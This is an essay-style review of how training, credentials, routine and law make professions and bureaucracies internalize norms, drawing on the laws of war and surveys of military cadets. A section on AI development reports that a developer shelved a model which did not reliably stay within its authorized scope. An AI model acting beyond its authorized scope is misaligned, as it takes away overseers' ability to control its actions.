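# Professions and bureaucracies as carriers of internalized norms

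## What it means for a profession or a bureaucracy to carry a norm

A norm is a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. For example, doctors do not abandon their patients, judges do not take gifts from litigants, and states do not trade in slaves. The definition comes from the study of international relations, where Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) reported that it was already generally accepted. Norms differ from other rules because people feel they ought to follow them. People who break a norm expect disapproval, so they explain themselves, and researchers can study their explanations. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of the United States, which showed that it recognized a norm against land mines by explaining why it still used them in South Korea.

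A profession is an occupation with long training, an entry credential, a code of conduct and the power to discipline its members. The credential is a certificate of competence, called a licence where it is illegal to work without one. Medicine and law are the standard cases. A bureaucracy is an organization that works through offices, written rules, specialized staff and standard procedures. Ministries, armies, the World Bank and most large companies are bureaucracies. The two overlap, since armies employ doctors and ministries employ lawyers. Either can carry a norm, meaning that it passes the norm on to new members and keeps it in force after the people who first argued for it have gone.

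Newcomers learn and adopt a group's norms through socialization. Checkel (2013), in *Socialization and Organized Political Violence*, follows an older sociological tradition in treating internalization as the endpoint of this process, where people follow a norm almost automatically, without weighing whether to.

### From campaign to habit

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life cycle of a norm into emergence, cascade and internalization. A norm emerges when committed individuals, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, persuade a first group of states. For example, Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and then campaigned for the treaty that became the first Geneva Convention, against commanders who regarded captured medical staff as spoils of war. Many norms never get past this stage. Once a critical mass of states (rarely less than a third) has adopted the norm,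 a cascade follows. Other states then adopt it quickly and without much pressure at home, because they want legitimacy, want to fit in, or care what their peers think of them. It took more than eighty years, from the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848 to 1930, for twenty states to give women the vote, but some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. A norm is internalized when people stop debating it in public.

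Finnemore and Sikkink identify professional training as one of two drivers of the third stage. It passes on technical knowledge and also teaches people to value some things above others. Medical schools train doctors to value life above all else, while armies train soldiers to sacrifice life for certain strategic goals. Economists have their own bias. At the World Bank, many staff economists resisted projects aimed at poverty and basic needs because nobody could quantify many of the costs and benefits, so the projects failed the test of "good economics". As ministries and international organizations hire more professionals, Finnemore and Sikkink expect policy to reflect those professions' biases.

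The other driver is repetition, an idea borrowed from an old theory of European integration. According to that theory, officials who keep meeting over joint technical work come to trust one another, the trust becomes a habit, and the habit in time changes whom they identify with. A new procedure can change people's values without anyone intending it.

This part of the article has less evidence behind it than the part on cascades, which rests on a count of countries and dates. Finnemore and Sikkink cite case studies for their claims about economists and lawyers in Europe, but assert their claims about doctors and soldiers without support.

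One of their examples of a finished norm also looks less settled now. In 1998 they wrote that few people still discussed whether medical personnel should have immunity in war. Gillard (2026), writing for the London institute Chatham House, describes respect for the laws of war as eroded in many current conflicts, most visibly in medical care. According to Chatham House, the World Health Organization reported in May 2025 that only 19 of Gaza's 36 hospitals were still operating and that at least 94 per cent of all its hospitals had been damaged or destroyed. Damage figures alone don't show why anyone fired. A belligerent who claims that a hospital hid a command post is still arguing within the norm, and by the land-mine test the excuse is evidence that the norm exists. But people who have to argue over a norm don't take it for granted. Either internalization can be reversed, or diplomats and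 lawyers had internalized this norm but the people who choose targets never fully had.

### An order to strike a hospital

Suppose a commander orders an artillery officer to shell a building that she knows to be a working hospital. She does not fire.

The law supports her. According to *The protection of hospitals during armed conflicts*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which Dunant helped to found, a hospital is protected unless a party to the conflict uses it for acts harmful to the enemy, for instance as a weapons depot or an observation post. In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that the hospital is not being used this way. Even if it is, the attacker must give a warning, wait for any time limit to expire, and weigh the harm to patients against the military gain. Here nobody has seen any such use or sent a warning, so the order is unlawful, but that does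 not settle why she held her fire.

An officer ordered to fire may hold back because she fears punishment. According to ICRC teaching material, a superior's order is no defence to a war crime if the soldier knew, or could reasonably have known, what made the order unlawful, and the soldier must refuse such an order. If the officer thinks a court may one day examine her actions, she has a reason not to fire. But disobedience also carries penalties, usually more immediate ones, which give her a reason to fire. Whether she holds back therefore depends on which authority she expects to punish her.

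Or she may have worked out that the strike would not benefit her side. Similar reasoning seems to have saved the hospital in Kodok, a town in South Sudan, in April 2017. *The Roots of Restraint in War*, a 2018 study by Terry and McQuinn for the ICRC, describes what happened. With three armed forces about to clash in the town, the ICRC evacuated staff and patients, padlocked the hospital's wooden doors and sent messages to its contacts at various levels of each command, insisting that they respect the hospital. Fighters looted the whole town, including the ICRC's own compound, but at the hospital they looted only the outer yard, and the padlocks were still in place afterwards. The same approach had failed at other hospitals, so respect for the law alone may not explain the outcome. On further analysis, the ICRC concluded that a desire to keep the population in the town was a major factor in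 the order to protect the building. If the commanders had wanted the town empty, they might not have protected the hospital.

Checkel notes in *Why Comply?* that scholars who explain compliance by coercion and incentives group fear and calculation together. The distinction matters here because a working tribunal can strengthen fear, while calculation depends on what happens to bring an advantage in the fighting.

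A third explanation is that she is doing what people expect of someone in her position. Checkel (2005), in *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe*, calls this role playing and distinguishes it from both strategic calculation and a real change of mind. The role player has learnt how officers in her army behave and does the same, whether or not she agrees. Officers here check each target against a list of protected sites and query the order when they find a match, so she does too. She still thinks about what to do, but she considers what an officer does rather than what she stands to gain. If she is posted to a unit whose seniors laugh at the list, the same wish to fit in may lead her to fire on a protected site.

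Finally, she may never see the strike as an option. She sees the hospital on the map, assumes the order is a mistake, and calls back to ask for the right coordinates.

In his 2013 paper, Checkel classifies this as "type II" socialization and role playing as "type I". In type II, people accept the group's norms as right and come to take them for granted. The hospital case shows that someone can accept a norm without taking it for granted. An officer may be convinced that shelling a hospital is wrong, still feel pressure to obey the order, and refuse after ten difficult minutes. She accepts the norm but still weighs it against the order. The officer who asked for new coordinates took the norm for granted, so only he or she internalized it in the strict sense.

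It is the strongest of the four because a commander can't bargain with someone who is not deliberating. With the other three, he can promise immunity to an officer who fears a court, show a calculating officer that the strike would win the battle, or change what the unit expects of a role player. Terry and McQuinn take a milder view, based on research on state armies and rebel groups. They argue that law is vital in setting the standard, but that getting individuals to internalize the values behind it is a more durable way to promote restraint. If the commander repeats the order and specifies that he means the hospital, however, the officer has to weigh the option after all. Internalization therefore probably works best when nobody names the option aloud.

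A strong norm can also be a bad one. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that slavery once rested on a norm that its supporters thought proper and others accepted as obvious. Checkel cites research on failed international interventions in civil wars, where certain ideas about resolving local conflict were so deeply embedded that nobody questioned them.

This fourth state is the hardest to observe for the same reason that it is so strong. The hospital is still standing in the evening in every version of the story, so the outcome doesn't show which state produced it. Terry and McQuinn point out that identifying restraint requires showing that something could have happened and did not, and that a lull in attacks may only mean that fighters have deserted, weapons have run short or the weather has turned. Internalization adds a further difficulty, because a person who never considered an act has no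 reason to justify leaving it undone, and so explanations are missing where the norm is firmest.

Finnemore and Sikkink found an example in *International Organization*, the journal that published them. In its first fifty years, it had run only one article on any issue related to gender or women. They suspect that authors did not think of writing or submitting such work, and do not suggest that the editors rejected it. Anyone searching the journal's files for rejection letters would therefore have found no sign of a norm.

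Checkel suggests listening in interviews for unreflective answers such as "this is just the way we do things". That helps, but a well-drilled role player can give the same answer. A better test, where the historical record allows it, is to look at what people did when fear, advantage and expectation all favored breaking the norm.

### Persons, occupations and organizations

A norm that one officer has internalized can also belong to an occupation, whose members teach it and hold one another to it across many employers, or to an organization, through its rules and procedures. These three need not occur together, though people often speak as if they do.

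In 1859, Dunant personally held a norm that nobody else who mattered shared. No army had it in its rules, so he had to talk commanders into it. The World Bank's economists held a norm that came from their occupation rather than their employer. They had learnt what counts as good economics before they joined the bank, and they applied that standard against projects that others there wanted. An army surgeon is in a similar position, trained to put life first but working in an organization that trains most of its people to risk it.

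An organization can follow a norm that few of its members have internalized. If a staff office deletes protected sites such as hospitals from the target list before the artillery receives it, the artillery officer is never ordered to fire on them, and it makes no difference what she or the clerk thinks about hospitals. Real armies show this gap between official norms and members' beliefs. The Australian Army's leadership uses a short list of official values to define the institution, and added "respect" to it in 2013. Yet The Cove, the army's professional-development site, describes junior soldiers' scepticism towards abstract legal principles as one of the biggest challenges in teaching restraint. Manekin (2017), in *The limits of socialization and the underproduction of military violence*, argues more generally that even powerful military socialization has limits. Leaders may also fail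 to uphold the official norm. Terry and McQuinn distinguish violence that leaders order from violence that they merely tolerate, and an army with an excellent manual may still tolerate attacks on clinics.

Each kind of norm leaves different evidence. If the norm is the person's own, she should keep it after she leaves the group. Checkel (2017), in *Socialization and violence*, treats the persistence of norms in people who leave a group as something that varies and needs explaining. If the norm belongs to the occupation, members should behave alike under different employers. If it belongs to the organization, conduct should stay the same as the staff changes.

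People who already hold a norm may choose a career that prizes it. This produces a selection effect, a difference caused by who joins rather than by what the group teaches. Checkel criticizes much of the older research on military socialization for never controlling for this, so recruits who seemed to have absorbed military values may already have held those values when they joined.

### What restraint could mean in AI development

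Terry and McQuinn define restraint in war as behaviour that indicates deliberate actions to limit the use of violence. The counterpart in artificial intelligence is deliberately delaying, limiting or refusing to train, deploy or publish a system because of its dangers. The actors who matter most are the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and the people who work for them. Restraint there could take several forms:

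- A developer decides not to train a system at all.
- It makes training conditional on safeguards, and starts or continues a run only once they are in place.
- It trains a model and does not deploy it, or lets only a few outsiders use it.
- A company or a researcher does not publish a method, a result or a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system).
- An individual refuses to take part, by declining a task or by resigning.

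The word "deliberately" matters here as much as in war. A company that trains nothing because it can't get the chips isn't showing restraint, just as an artillery battery that has run out of shells isn't. The officer's four reasons also apply to developers: a developer may hold a model back because it fears a regulator, because a launch would drive away customers, because its peers expect it to, or because nobody there would think of releasing such a model.

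The question became pressing in 2026 because executives at AI developers were by then deciding case by case to hold systems back. OpenAI, for example, dropped the planned release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Executives can reverse such decisions, and Anthropic, another frontier developer, had already withdrawn a written pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, February 2026).

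## Theories of how training, credentials and routines make a norm automatic

Finnemore and Sikkink say that training and repetition drive internalization, but they do not trace either process step by step. Sociologists and lawyers have described the steps in more detail for training, credentials, office routine and domestic law. Rival theories explain much of the same conduct without assuming that a profession or bureaucracy changes what its members value.

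### Training

The artillery officer who was ordered to shell a hospital assumed the order was a mistake and asked for new coordinates. Her years as a cadet could have produced that response in several steps.

The process begins with admission. An artillery school mostly takes young people who have never commanded a gun, and newcomers are probably easier to teach than people with settled opinions. *Why Comply?*, Checkel's comparison of how Germany and Ukraine responded to European norms on citizenship and minority rights, offers some support. Learning and persuasion explained more of the response in Ukraine, where many politicians were novices, while calculation and pressure explained more in Germany, which had long-established traditions on the subject. But inexperience may not have made the difference, since Ukraine's institutions were also more centralized and Checkel called the study a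 plausibility probe.

Next the school has cadets rehearse the approved act until it no longer takes attention. If a cadet checks every target against the list of protected sites, even in exercises with no such site on the map, she never learns to fire without checking. Rehearsal suits acts that recur, but an officer may have to refuse an unlawful order only once in a career, or never, so she will not have practised refusing unless her instructors staged such an order.

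A trainee also imitates her seniors. If an instructor skips the checklist whenever an exercise runs late, the trainee learns that she needs to use it only on inspection days, regardless of the manual. Sociologists call what trainees learn this way the hidden curriculum.

Finally, the school rewards some conduct with marks, praise and good postings, but the account doesn't fully explain how rewarded conduct becomes an internal norm. A cadet who checks the list for the sake of her marks is responding to an incentive. The norm is internal only if she keeps checking when nobody marks her. Perhaps after hundreds of exercises she stops thinking about the marks and comes to see the check as part of gunnery. That is plausible, but Checkel complained in 2001 that early research in this tradition had mostly studied cases where internalization was nearly complete, and so had overlooked how people reached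 that point.

### Credentials

Training changes people one at a time. To explain why the same norm appears in many organizations at once, scholars usually cite *The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983), which asks why organizations are so similar. The German sociologist Max Weber, whose image of the cage the paper borrows, had attributed the spread of bureaucracy to the market and the modern state. DiMaggio and Powell argued that the state and the professions now drove it.

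DiMaggio and Powell called the growing likeness among organizations isomorphism and described three processes behind it. Coercive isomorphism results from pressure by governments and others on whom an organization depends. Mimetic isomorphism is copying other organizations, which is common when nobody knows what works. In normative isomorphism, organizations grow alike because they hire people with the same professional training.

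The three can operate together, as they did at WNET, a public television station in New York. Harrison (2024) recounts in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* how the Reagan administration sharply cut the government funding the station relied on, which gave its managers a reason not to upset critics in Washington. Consultants advised them to bring the station's many small, autonomous departments under central control. The same few consulting firms were recommending a handful of models across the country, and WNET came to resemble other broadcasters.

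The normative process starts in universities, which define competent work and teach that definition to everyone who wants to enter the occupation. Employers then hire people with the credential. Graduates keep in touch through associations, journals and job changes, and they measure their practice against that of peers elsewhere. Employers fill senior posts with people from the usual background. After a few rounds of this selection, managers who have never met see the same problem in a set of facts and choose the same remedy. DiMaggio and Powell therefore expected an organization to resemble others in its field more closely the more it relied on academic credentials in hiring and the more its managers took part in professional associations.

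The World Bank's economists, who share a test of good economics, fit this account well. But people can behave alike without having internalized anything. As a new professor at Yale in 1979, Powell used to watch students in jeans and bright colours dash into the bathrooms when recruiters from consulting firms visited, and come out in white shirts and navy jackets. The students had not yet joined a firm, so none had trained them, but they knew what recruiters expected and dressed for it. Normative isomorphism is a theory of how organizations come to resemble one another, and it does not settle how deeply their members hold the norms they share.

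Professions also need particular conditions to make organizations alike. Powell (2023) restated the iron cage argument in a lecture, *The Iron Cage Revisited*. Where competition is fierce, organizations in the same niche become alike because the market eliminates the rest. Professional projects and certification matter where competition is weaker and the field has a clear structure, meaning roughly that its members know who belongs to it and whom to watch. On this reading, a norm that costs its followers business is more likely to survive in a public hospital than in a crowded market.

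Powell also listed objections he would raise if he were reviewing the paper today. The paper had no theory of how people give up an old practice, which they may have to do before a new one can take hold. It also didn't explain what happens when different groups of professionals clash. Both gaps matter for restraint, which often requires people to abandon an existing practice against the wishes of colleagues with different training.

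### Routine

A norm can also enter an organization through its paperwork. Someone writes a rule for a reason, and an office turns the rule into a line on a form that staff fill in every day. The people who remember the reason retire, and their successors learn to fill in the form without learning why the line is there. By then, skipping the line takes more effort than completing it, because the next office sends incomplete forms back.

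Hopf (2010), in *The logic of habit in international relations*, gives the most direct account of how people who live with such routines think. Scholars of international relations had mostly worked with two logics of action. Under the logic of consequences, people ask what they stand to gain, and under the logic of appropriateness, they ask what someone in their position ought to do. Hopf argued that much conduct follows neither. Habit supplies both a reading of the situation and a response, so people never compare alternatives. He used this idea to reinterpret lasting friendship between states, in which officials no longer think of war with each other, and lasting enmity, in which they read every move by the other side as hostile.

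The logic of habit comes closer than any other theory here to internalization in the strict sense, and it also explains why internalization can fail suddenly. Habit protects a norm well against everyday temptation, but it depends on familiar cues and so protects the norm poorly in new situations. An officer who always checks the protected-sites list may not think of it when she gets a new computer system that displays targets differently, or when she joins a foreign unit with different forms. The habit can also break when somebody asks aloud why the unit bothers with the list.

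A habit may also lack the sense of obligation that a norm carries. A clerk can stamp a safety form for twenty years without caring about safety, and if a manager abolishes the form, he will stop stamping it and won't mind.

### Law

The fourth mechanism carries rules from treaties into the daily work of officials. Harold Koh, a Yale law professor, set it out in a lecture, *How Is International Human Rights Law Enforced?* (1999), which begins with a year he spent in England, where everyone drove on the left. One driver might do so by coincidence. Others conform only when it is convenient, like the Scots Koh imagines swerving to the right on empty roads in the Hebrides. Others comply to avoid a ticket or an oncoming car, just as a driver slows from 100 miles an hour to 60 when he sees a police car. Koh reserves the word "obedience" for people who have made the rule part of their own values.

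States can move along this scale through what Koh calls transnational legal process, which consists of interaction, interpretation and internalization. Campaigners, governments or litigants take a dispute to a body that can declare what the law requires, such as a court or treaty committee. That body interprets the international rule for the case. The state then writes the interpretation into its statutes, regulations and compliance procedures, and its officials apply it as their own law.

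Koh had tried to start this process himself. In the early 1990s he and his students sued foreign officials in American courts, and a court in Massachusetts awarded $47.5 million against a former Guatemalan defence minister. To decide such a case, an American judge has to say what international law forbids, and later judges and government lawyers can cite the ruling. Koh thinks critics who see only weak pressure between governments miss this "vertical" route from international rules into domestic institutions.

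Koh's favourite illustration is the seat belt. He recalled that nobody wore one twenty-five years before the lecture. Then the police handed out tickets, and people realized that belts reduced injuries and insurance costs. The rule gained legitimacy, slogans appealed to the public, and regulators made manufacturers build belts into cars. By the time of the lecture, Koh's children had "wholly internalized the norm".

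The example is persuasive about the outcome, but Koh holds that all these forces worked in combination, so it does not show how much the law would have achieved without the tickets. One of the forces was the unbearable noise that cars had begun to make until the driver buckled up, and a driver who buckles up to stop the noise has not internalized the norm.

South Africa, which Koh calls the best international example, raises a similar problem. In his account, outsiders pressed the country for years and it eventually absorbed human rights law into its constitution. But opponents of apartheid took over the government in 1994. Many of the people who applied the new rules had held those values all along, so the change may owe more to who held office than to anything officials learnt.

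Koh also uses "internalize" both for a state that changes its laws and for a person who changes her values. A parliament can adopt a treaty on the protection of hospitals without the artillery officer ever hearing of it. For the rule to reach her, military lawyers have to put it into manuals and approval procedures, and instructors have to teach it. So the legal mechanism depends on the other three to reach individuals.

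### Good norms and bad ones

These mechanisms can transmit bad norms as well as good ones. Cadets can learn to shell villages through the same rehearsal, imitation and rewards that teach them to check for hospitals. DiMaggio and Powell argued that organizations become more alike without necessarily becoming more efficient, and their argument gives no reason to think that organizations become more decent either. Hopf's logic of habit applies to rivalries as well as friendships. Apartheid was also a body of statutes that trained officials administered through standard procedures.

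Professions have to justify their privileges in public, which may eliminate some bad norms. A medical association that openly put its members' income before patients' lives would find it hard to keep its monopoly. But public scrutiny only works on norms that outsiders can see and understand, so it does little about habits inside an operating theatre or a classified programme. It doesn't work at all where the public shares the bad norm.

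### Selection

The simplest rival explanation is the selection effect. Someone who hates seeing people suffer applies to medical school, an interviewer likes her answers, and she stays while classmates with other priorities leave for better-paid work. Twenty years later she behaves as doctors should, but she would have done so anyway.

Selection can be mistaken for learning. Suppose 100 students enter a school and 60 of them already hold a norm. If 20 of the other 40 drop out, the share who hold it rises from 60 to 75 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind. A survey comparing first-year and final-year classes would seem to show a large effect of training, and only a study that followed the same students would reveal that there was none.

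A norm is no less real when a profession maintains it by admitting only people who already hold it. But if selection explains most of the members' adherence to the norm, reformers will achieve little with a new ethics course and may achieve a lot by changing the admissions policy. The norm also depends on a supply of suitable applicants, which the profession may not control.

### Incentives

On this explanation, people follow norms because they benefit from doing so, or because breaking them would harm them too much. Checkel says it assumes that agents adjust their strategies but leave an institution with the same preferences they had when they entered. Koh's realists trace obedience to power and his rational-choice theorists trace it to self-interest, but both share this view of motives.

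A licence gives a member a strong incentive to follow the rules, because losing it means losing her livelihood. Let *p* be the chance that she will lose the licence for a breach, *L* the future earnings she would give up by moving to her next best job, and *g* the gain from the breach. If she cares only about money, she keeps to the rule as long as *p* × *L* is greater than *g*. With a 2 per cent risk and a million pounds at stake, she turns down any bribe below £20,000. The threat is weak when the authorities rarely investigate or when she could earn nearly as much without the licence.

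Checkel points out that many scholars who write about norms describe officials who give way to public shaming because they have calculated what they would lose by resisting. He calls this social sanctioning, and it belongs with incentives even though the penalty is not financial.

Koh objects that under such theories the decision to obey "remains perpetually calculated, never internally felt", as if a driver worked out at every junction whether to stop for a red light. Defenders of the incentive account can reasonably reply that calculation takes effort, so a sensible driver decides once that stopping is in her interest and then follows the rule without further thought until something important changes. She looks exactly like someone who has internalized the norm until the penalties disappear and she notices. She may then stop obeying, while someone who had internalized it would continue.

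Incentives can explain why even unlikely states follow the law. Koh mentions that Libya, which he calls a rogue state, tended to follow international rules on letters of credit fastidiously. He offers this as evidence against the theory that only liberal democracies take law seriously, but it also fits the incentive account, because a country will find it hard to import anything if foreign banks refuse its letters of credit.

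### Competition for work

The sociologist Andrew Abbott offers a less obvious rival theory in *The System of Professions* (1988). He argues that professions depend on controlling tasks and compete for that control, which he calls jurisdiction. A profession claims a kind of problem by showing that its abstract knowledge equips its members to diagnose and treat it, and it presses the claim in law, before the public and in the workplace. When one profession gains jurisdiction, another usually loses it. In the United States, for instance, people once took their personal troubles to the clergy, but neurologists and then psychiatrists later took over much of that work.

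If Abbott is right, a code of conduct also helps a profession keep rivals out of its work. A rule that only doctors may prescribe a drug protects doctors from competition by pharmacists and nurses, as well as protecting patients from unqualified prescribers. A strict code helps persuade legislators that members deserve a monopoly. Members may sincerely believe all of it, but one would expect a profession to enforce the rules that exclude rivals more vigorously than those that inconvenience its own members.

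Abbott's view also bears on which norm an organization will follow. Seabrooke and Sending (2015), in *Open Systems of International Organization*, quote his observation that welfare agencies, criminal courts and consulting firms illustrate conflict between "the many forms of professional authority" more than a contrast between professions and bureaucracies. They apply it to bodies such as the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, where they interviewed staff and managers between 2011 and 2014. A national government can settle which ministry is responsible for an issue, but international organizations have no equivalent authority above them. Seabrooke and Sending argue that these organizations now compete almost like firms to define problems and sell solutions. In their view, the values of the professionals who move in and around the organizations explain more than each organization's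 internal culture does.

A norm can disappear from an organization without anyone changing their mind. Suppose lawyers approve every target in one war, and in the next war the army gives the job to data analysts to save time. The lawyers still believe that hospitals should not be attacked, but the army no longer consults them about targets.

### What each account predicts

These explanations overlap so much that a well-behaved profession is evidence for nearly all of them. They come apart on five questions.

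Checking whether conduct changes during training mainly tests the selection explanation, which implies that recruits arrive with the norm. The next question, as in the example of the speeding driver, is whether the conduct continues when sanctions lapse. A change of leader shows whether the norm depends on one person's wishes, but only if the new leader wants something different. It also matters whether following the norm goes against people's interests, because people easily follow a norm that serves them.

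The last question is which behavior members think needs explaining. When they take a norm for granted, they ask a colleague who breaks it to justify herself, but do not think to ask the others why they comply. If everyone instead weighs gains and losses before complying, members find a colleague who follows the rule at a heavy loss at least as puzzling as one who breaks it.

| Account | Does conduct change during training? | Does it persist when sanctions lapse? | Does it survive a change of leader? | Does it hold when it is costly? | Do members ask for justification only from violators? |
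|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Yes, in the same individuals | Yes | Yes, until the new leader changes the school | Yes, more often than among untrained people | Yes |
| Credentials | Yes, at university; little after hiring | Yes, while peers elsewhere keep to it | Yes, since the successor usually has the same schooling | No clear prediction; less likely where competition is fierce | Yes, among people with the same schooling |
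| Routine | Yes, through drill and repetition; hardly through lectures | Yes, while the procedure stays in place | Yes, unless the leader rewrites the procedure | Yes, until someone stops to weigh the cost | Yes |
| Law | Little; it changes after new statutes, rulings and procedures | Not at first; yes after long practice | Yes, if the leader needs a court or legislature to undo it | Often; those who want to break it look for a legal exception | Yes, and in legal terms |
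| Selection | No, except through dropouts | Yes | Yes, until the leader changes whom the organization admits | Yes | Yes |
| Incentives | Only as trainees learn what the penalties are | No | No, if the leader changes rewards and penalties | Only while the expected penalty exceeds the cost | No; someone who complies at a loss also has to explain |
| Competition for work | Yes, most of all in practices that set members apart from rivals | Yes for rules that protect members' work; otherwise doubtful | Yes, until another profession takes over the work | Yes if clients or rivals bear the cost; less so if members do | No; they also challenge outsiders who do the work, however well |

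The training and selection theories make nearly the same predictions in every column but the first. If a study finds that doctors hold firm under pressure even when they don't fear punishment, it therefore rules out simple incentives, but it doesn't show that they learned to do so in medical school. Researchers can separate the effects of training from those of selection by following people from before admission, or by finding a case where chance decided who received the training.

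The column on sanctions best distinguishes the incentive explanation from the others, but it is easy to misread. People may keep following a norm after enforcement stops because they have not heard that it stopped, expect it to resume, or still fear their colleagues' contempt. A month of continued compliance is therefore weak evidence against the incentive explanation, but calculation cannot easily explain ten years of it among people who know that nobody is checking.

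To assess Abbott's account, we can look at whom a profession punishes. If it punishes unlicensed competitors every year but almost never punishes a member for harming a client, its code mostly serves to keep competitors out, however sincerely members recite it.

Professions and bureaucracies combine these processes. A medical licensing system, for example, selects applicants, requires years of training, threatens members with the loss of their income and keeps competitors out. A single result therefore rarely identifies the cause. The most informative cases are those where the theories predict different outcomes, such as a burdensome norm that persists after its penalties have ended and the leader who introduced it has left.

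## Surveys of soldiers and officials before and after training

The first column of the table of predictions covers whether people change during training. The easiest way to find out is to ask trainees the same questions at the start and at the end. Armies suit this method because they train many people on a fixed schedule and have written down the norms they teach. Even so, the political scientist Andrew Bell described his study of American cadets as the first comparative survey of how soldiers take on norms of restraint (Bell (2022), in *Combatant socialization and norms of restraint*).

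### Three ways to become an officer

Bell compared three programmes that train officers for the US Army. The US Military Academy at West Point is a four-year residential college, the Reserve Officer Training Corps (ROTC) trains students part-time at civilian universities, and Officer Candidate School takes three months. In a summary for the ICRC, Bell writes that all three teach the same norms, drawn from the laws of war, military law and the army's own ethics and values, but that West Point spends more hours on them. The study therefore compares officers who received different amounts of training in the same norms, but no experimenter assigned them to the programmes.

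He surveyed 1,126 trainees, some starting their programme and others finishing it. Almost anyone will agree that soldiers should protect civilians, so he asked what the trainees would give up to do it. His questions rest on what he calls the combatant's trilemma, in which an officer wants to gain a military advantage, keep her own soldiers safe and spare civilians, but can usually manage at most two of these. *How to Train Your Dragoon*, Ratner's newsletter article about the research, gives the example of an enemy outpost beside a civilian house. An air strike destroys the outpost at no risk to the unit, but it may hit the house. Storming the outpost can spare the family, but some of the soldiers may die. If the unit does nothing, everyone is safe but the outpost remains.

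In their first year, both West Point and ROTC cadets tended to agree that killing a civilian was justified if it saved a soldier, and to disagree that it was justified for the sake of the mission. By their final year, both groups were less willing to kill a civilian for the mission. Ratner reports that West Point cadets also went from broadly accepting to broadly opposing killing a civilian to save a soldier, while ROTC cadets' views on this did not change.

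Trainees also rated, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that they would risk their own unit's safety to limit civilian deaths. At the start, trainees in all three programmes were ambivalent or put their unit first. By the end, the West Point cadets had come to put civilians first, while trainees in the two less intensive programmes had moved slightly or not at all.

It makes sense that the two norms need different amounts of training, because giving up a military objective is easier than accepting that people you live with may die. Bell concludes that even light training can strengthen the first kind of restraint, but that the second may take intensive socialization. This is discouraging for most armies, which can't afford four years of residential college for every officer, let alone every private.

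The surveys count against two explanations for the shift other than training. Bell also surveyed civilian students, whose answers stayed the same over their time at university, so growing from 18 to 22 does not explain it. West Point and ROTC cadets started with similar views, so it is also unlikely that West Point simply admitted people who already put civilians first.

Dropout is a more serious worry, because Bell compared different people at the start and the end instead of following the same ones. But a rough calculation suggests that a large shift could be only partly explained by cadets who cared less about civilians dropping out. Suppose that 100 cadets enter, that the 80 who will graduate average 3 on a five-point scale of concern for civilians, and that the 20 who will leave average 2. The entering class then averages 2.8 and the graduating class 3.0. For dropout alone to reverse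 a class's average view, many more cadets would have to leave, or those who left would have to hold much more extreme views.

Self-selection is harder to dismiss. An 18-year-old who chooses West Point signs up for four years of military life, while an ROTC cadet spends most of the week as an ordinary student. Both may give the same survey answers on the first day but differ in how willing they are to let the army shape them. If so, West Point's programme would have changed the ROTC cadets less than it changed its own cadets. Assigning places by lottery would settle the question, but the army doesn't do this.

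It is also unclear which part of West Point's training caused the shift. Cadets there take more law classes, but those classes do not seem to explain it. In interviews, graduates stressed ethics simulations, discussions of difficult decisions and contact with combat veterans. This fits the idea that trainees learn by rehearsing and by imitating their seniors, and it suggests that an army could add many hours of lectures to a short course without getting West Point's results.

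Any question of this kind can provide only limited evidence of internalization. After four years, a cadet knows which answer the academy prefers and may give it for that reason. Even a sincere answer shows only how she weighs civilians' lives against soldiers' lives when asked, and she might not have considered comparing them otherwise. Bell's results are therefore fairly good evidence that West Point changes what its cadets accept as right, but little evidence of what its graduates take for granted.

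### What veterans remembered

Bell then surveyed army veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan to see whether the difference lasted into combat. The veterans rated how far the officers who had led their units enforced the laws of war, put protecting civilians first, stressed ethical values and enforced rules in general. Bell compared the ratings for officers from West Point with those for officers from the other two programmes.

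Bell found a clear difference on only one of three measures of restraint. Veterans reported that West Point graduates enforced the laws of war more often. The graduates' ratings for values and for protecting civilians were also higher, but these differences were not statistically significant, since chance could too easily have produced them in such a small sample.

The fourth measure makes that result more convincing because veterans saw no difference in how strictly the two groups enforced ordinary rules. If West Point simply produced stricter officers, or if veterans thought better of West Pointers in every respect, the ratings for ordinary discipline should have differed too.

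Bell also found that veterans who recalled a leader telling them that protecting civilians was right, or part of who they were as American soldiers, were much more likely to say that their unit had put civilians first. The link held when he controlled for discipline, morale, enemy threat, time under fire, population density and year of deployment. But each veteran reported both the leader's message and the unit's conduct, years after the event, and the two questions are close in meaning. Someone who is proud of his unit will probably remember both a principled leader and decent conduct. Bell got similar answers to several related questions, which makes a fluke less likely but doesn't correct for this bias in memory.

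Records of what units did would be better evidence than veterans' recollections. Terry and McQuinn cite a 2017 conference paper by Bell that used conflict data from the two wars. It suggests that units whose officers had more intensive training in restraint used less violence against civilians, even after accounting for the officers' ability as combat leaders. But the army did not assign officers to units at random, so West Point graduates may have served in places where restraint was easier.

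### Lawyers, comrades and tired cadets

Bell also did the research on state armies for Terry and McQuinn's 2018 study, surveying 409 members of the Australian army and 1,030 members of the Philippine army. This was the first known survey of serving soldiers about the laws of war, combat ethics and the treatment of civilians. In both armies, soldiers with more training in the laws of war had adopted norms of restraint more fully. A mix of briefings, class discussion, case studies and field exercises worked best.

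In an experiment within the survey, Bell asked Australian soldiers to imagine advising their commander on whether to attack an important bomb-maker in a residential area, where the attack would probably kill civilians. One version gave no further information. In a second, the unit's legal officer thought the attack would violate the laws of war. In a third, most of the unit considered it unethical. A fourth included both opinions.

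Each statement lowered support for the attack more among officers than among other ranks, and officers' support fell most when they received both. Terry and McQuinn present the results in a graph and do not discuss the size of the effects in the text.

An experiment like this avoids the problem of self-selection, because the soldiers did not choose which version they read. However, it tests how people react to a piece of advice, which is narrower than the effect of training. It also does not show whether they answered from conviction, fear of a court, or a wish to fit in. A norm can be automatic when the target is a hospital, but habit cannot settle the case of a bomb-maker in a house. Such an attack may be lawful even if civilians die, provided that the expected harm to them is not excessive, so an officer has to judge each case afresh.

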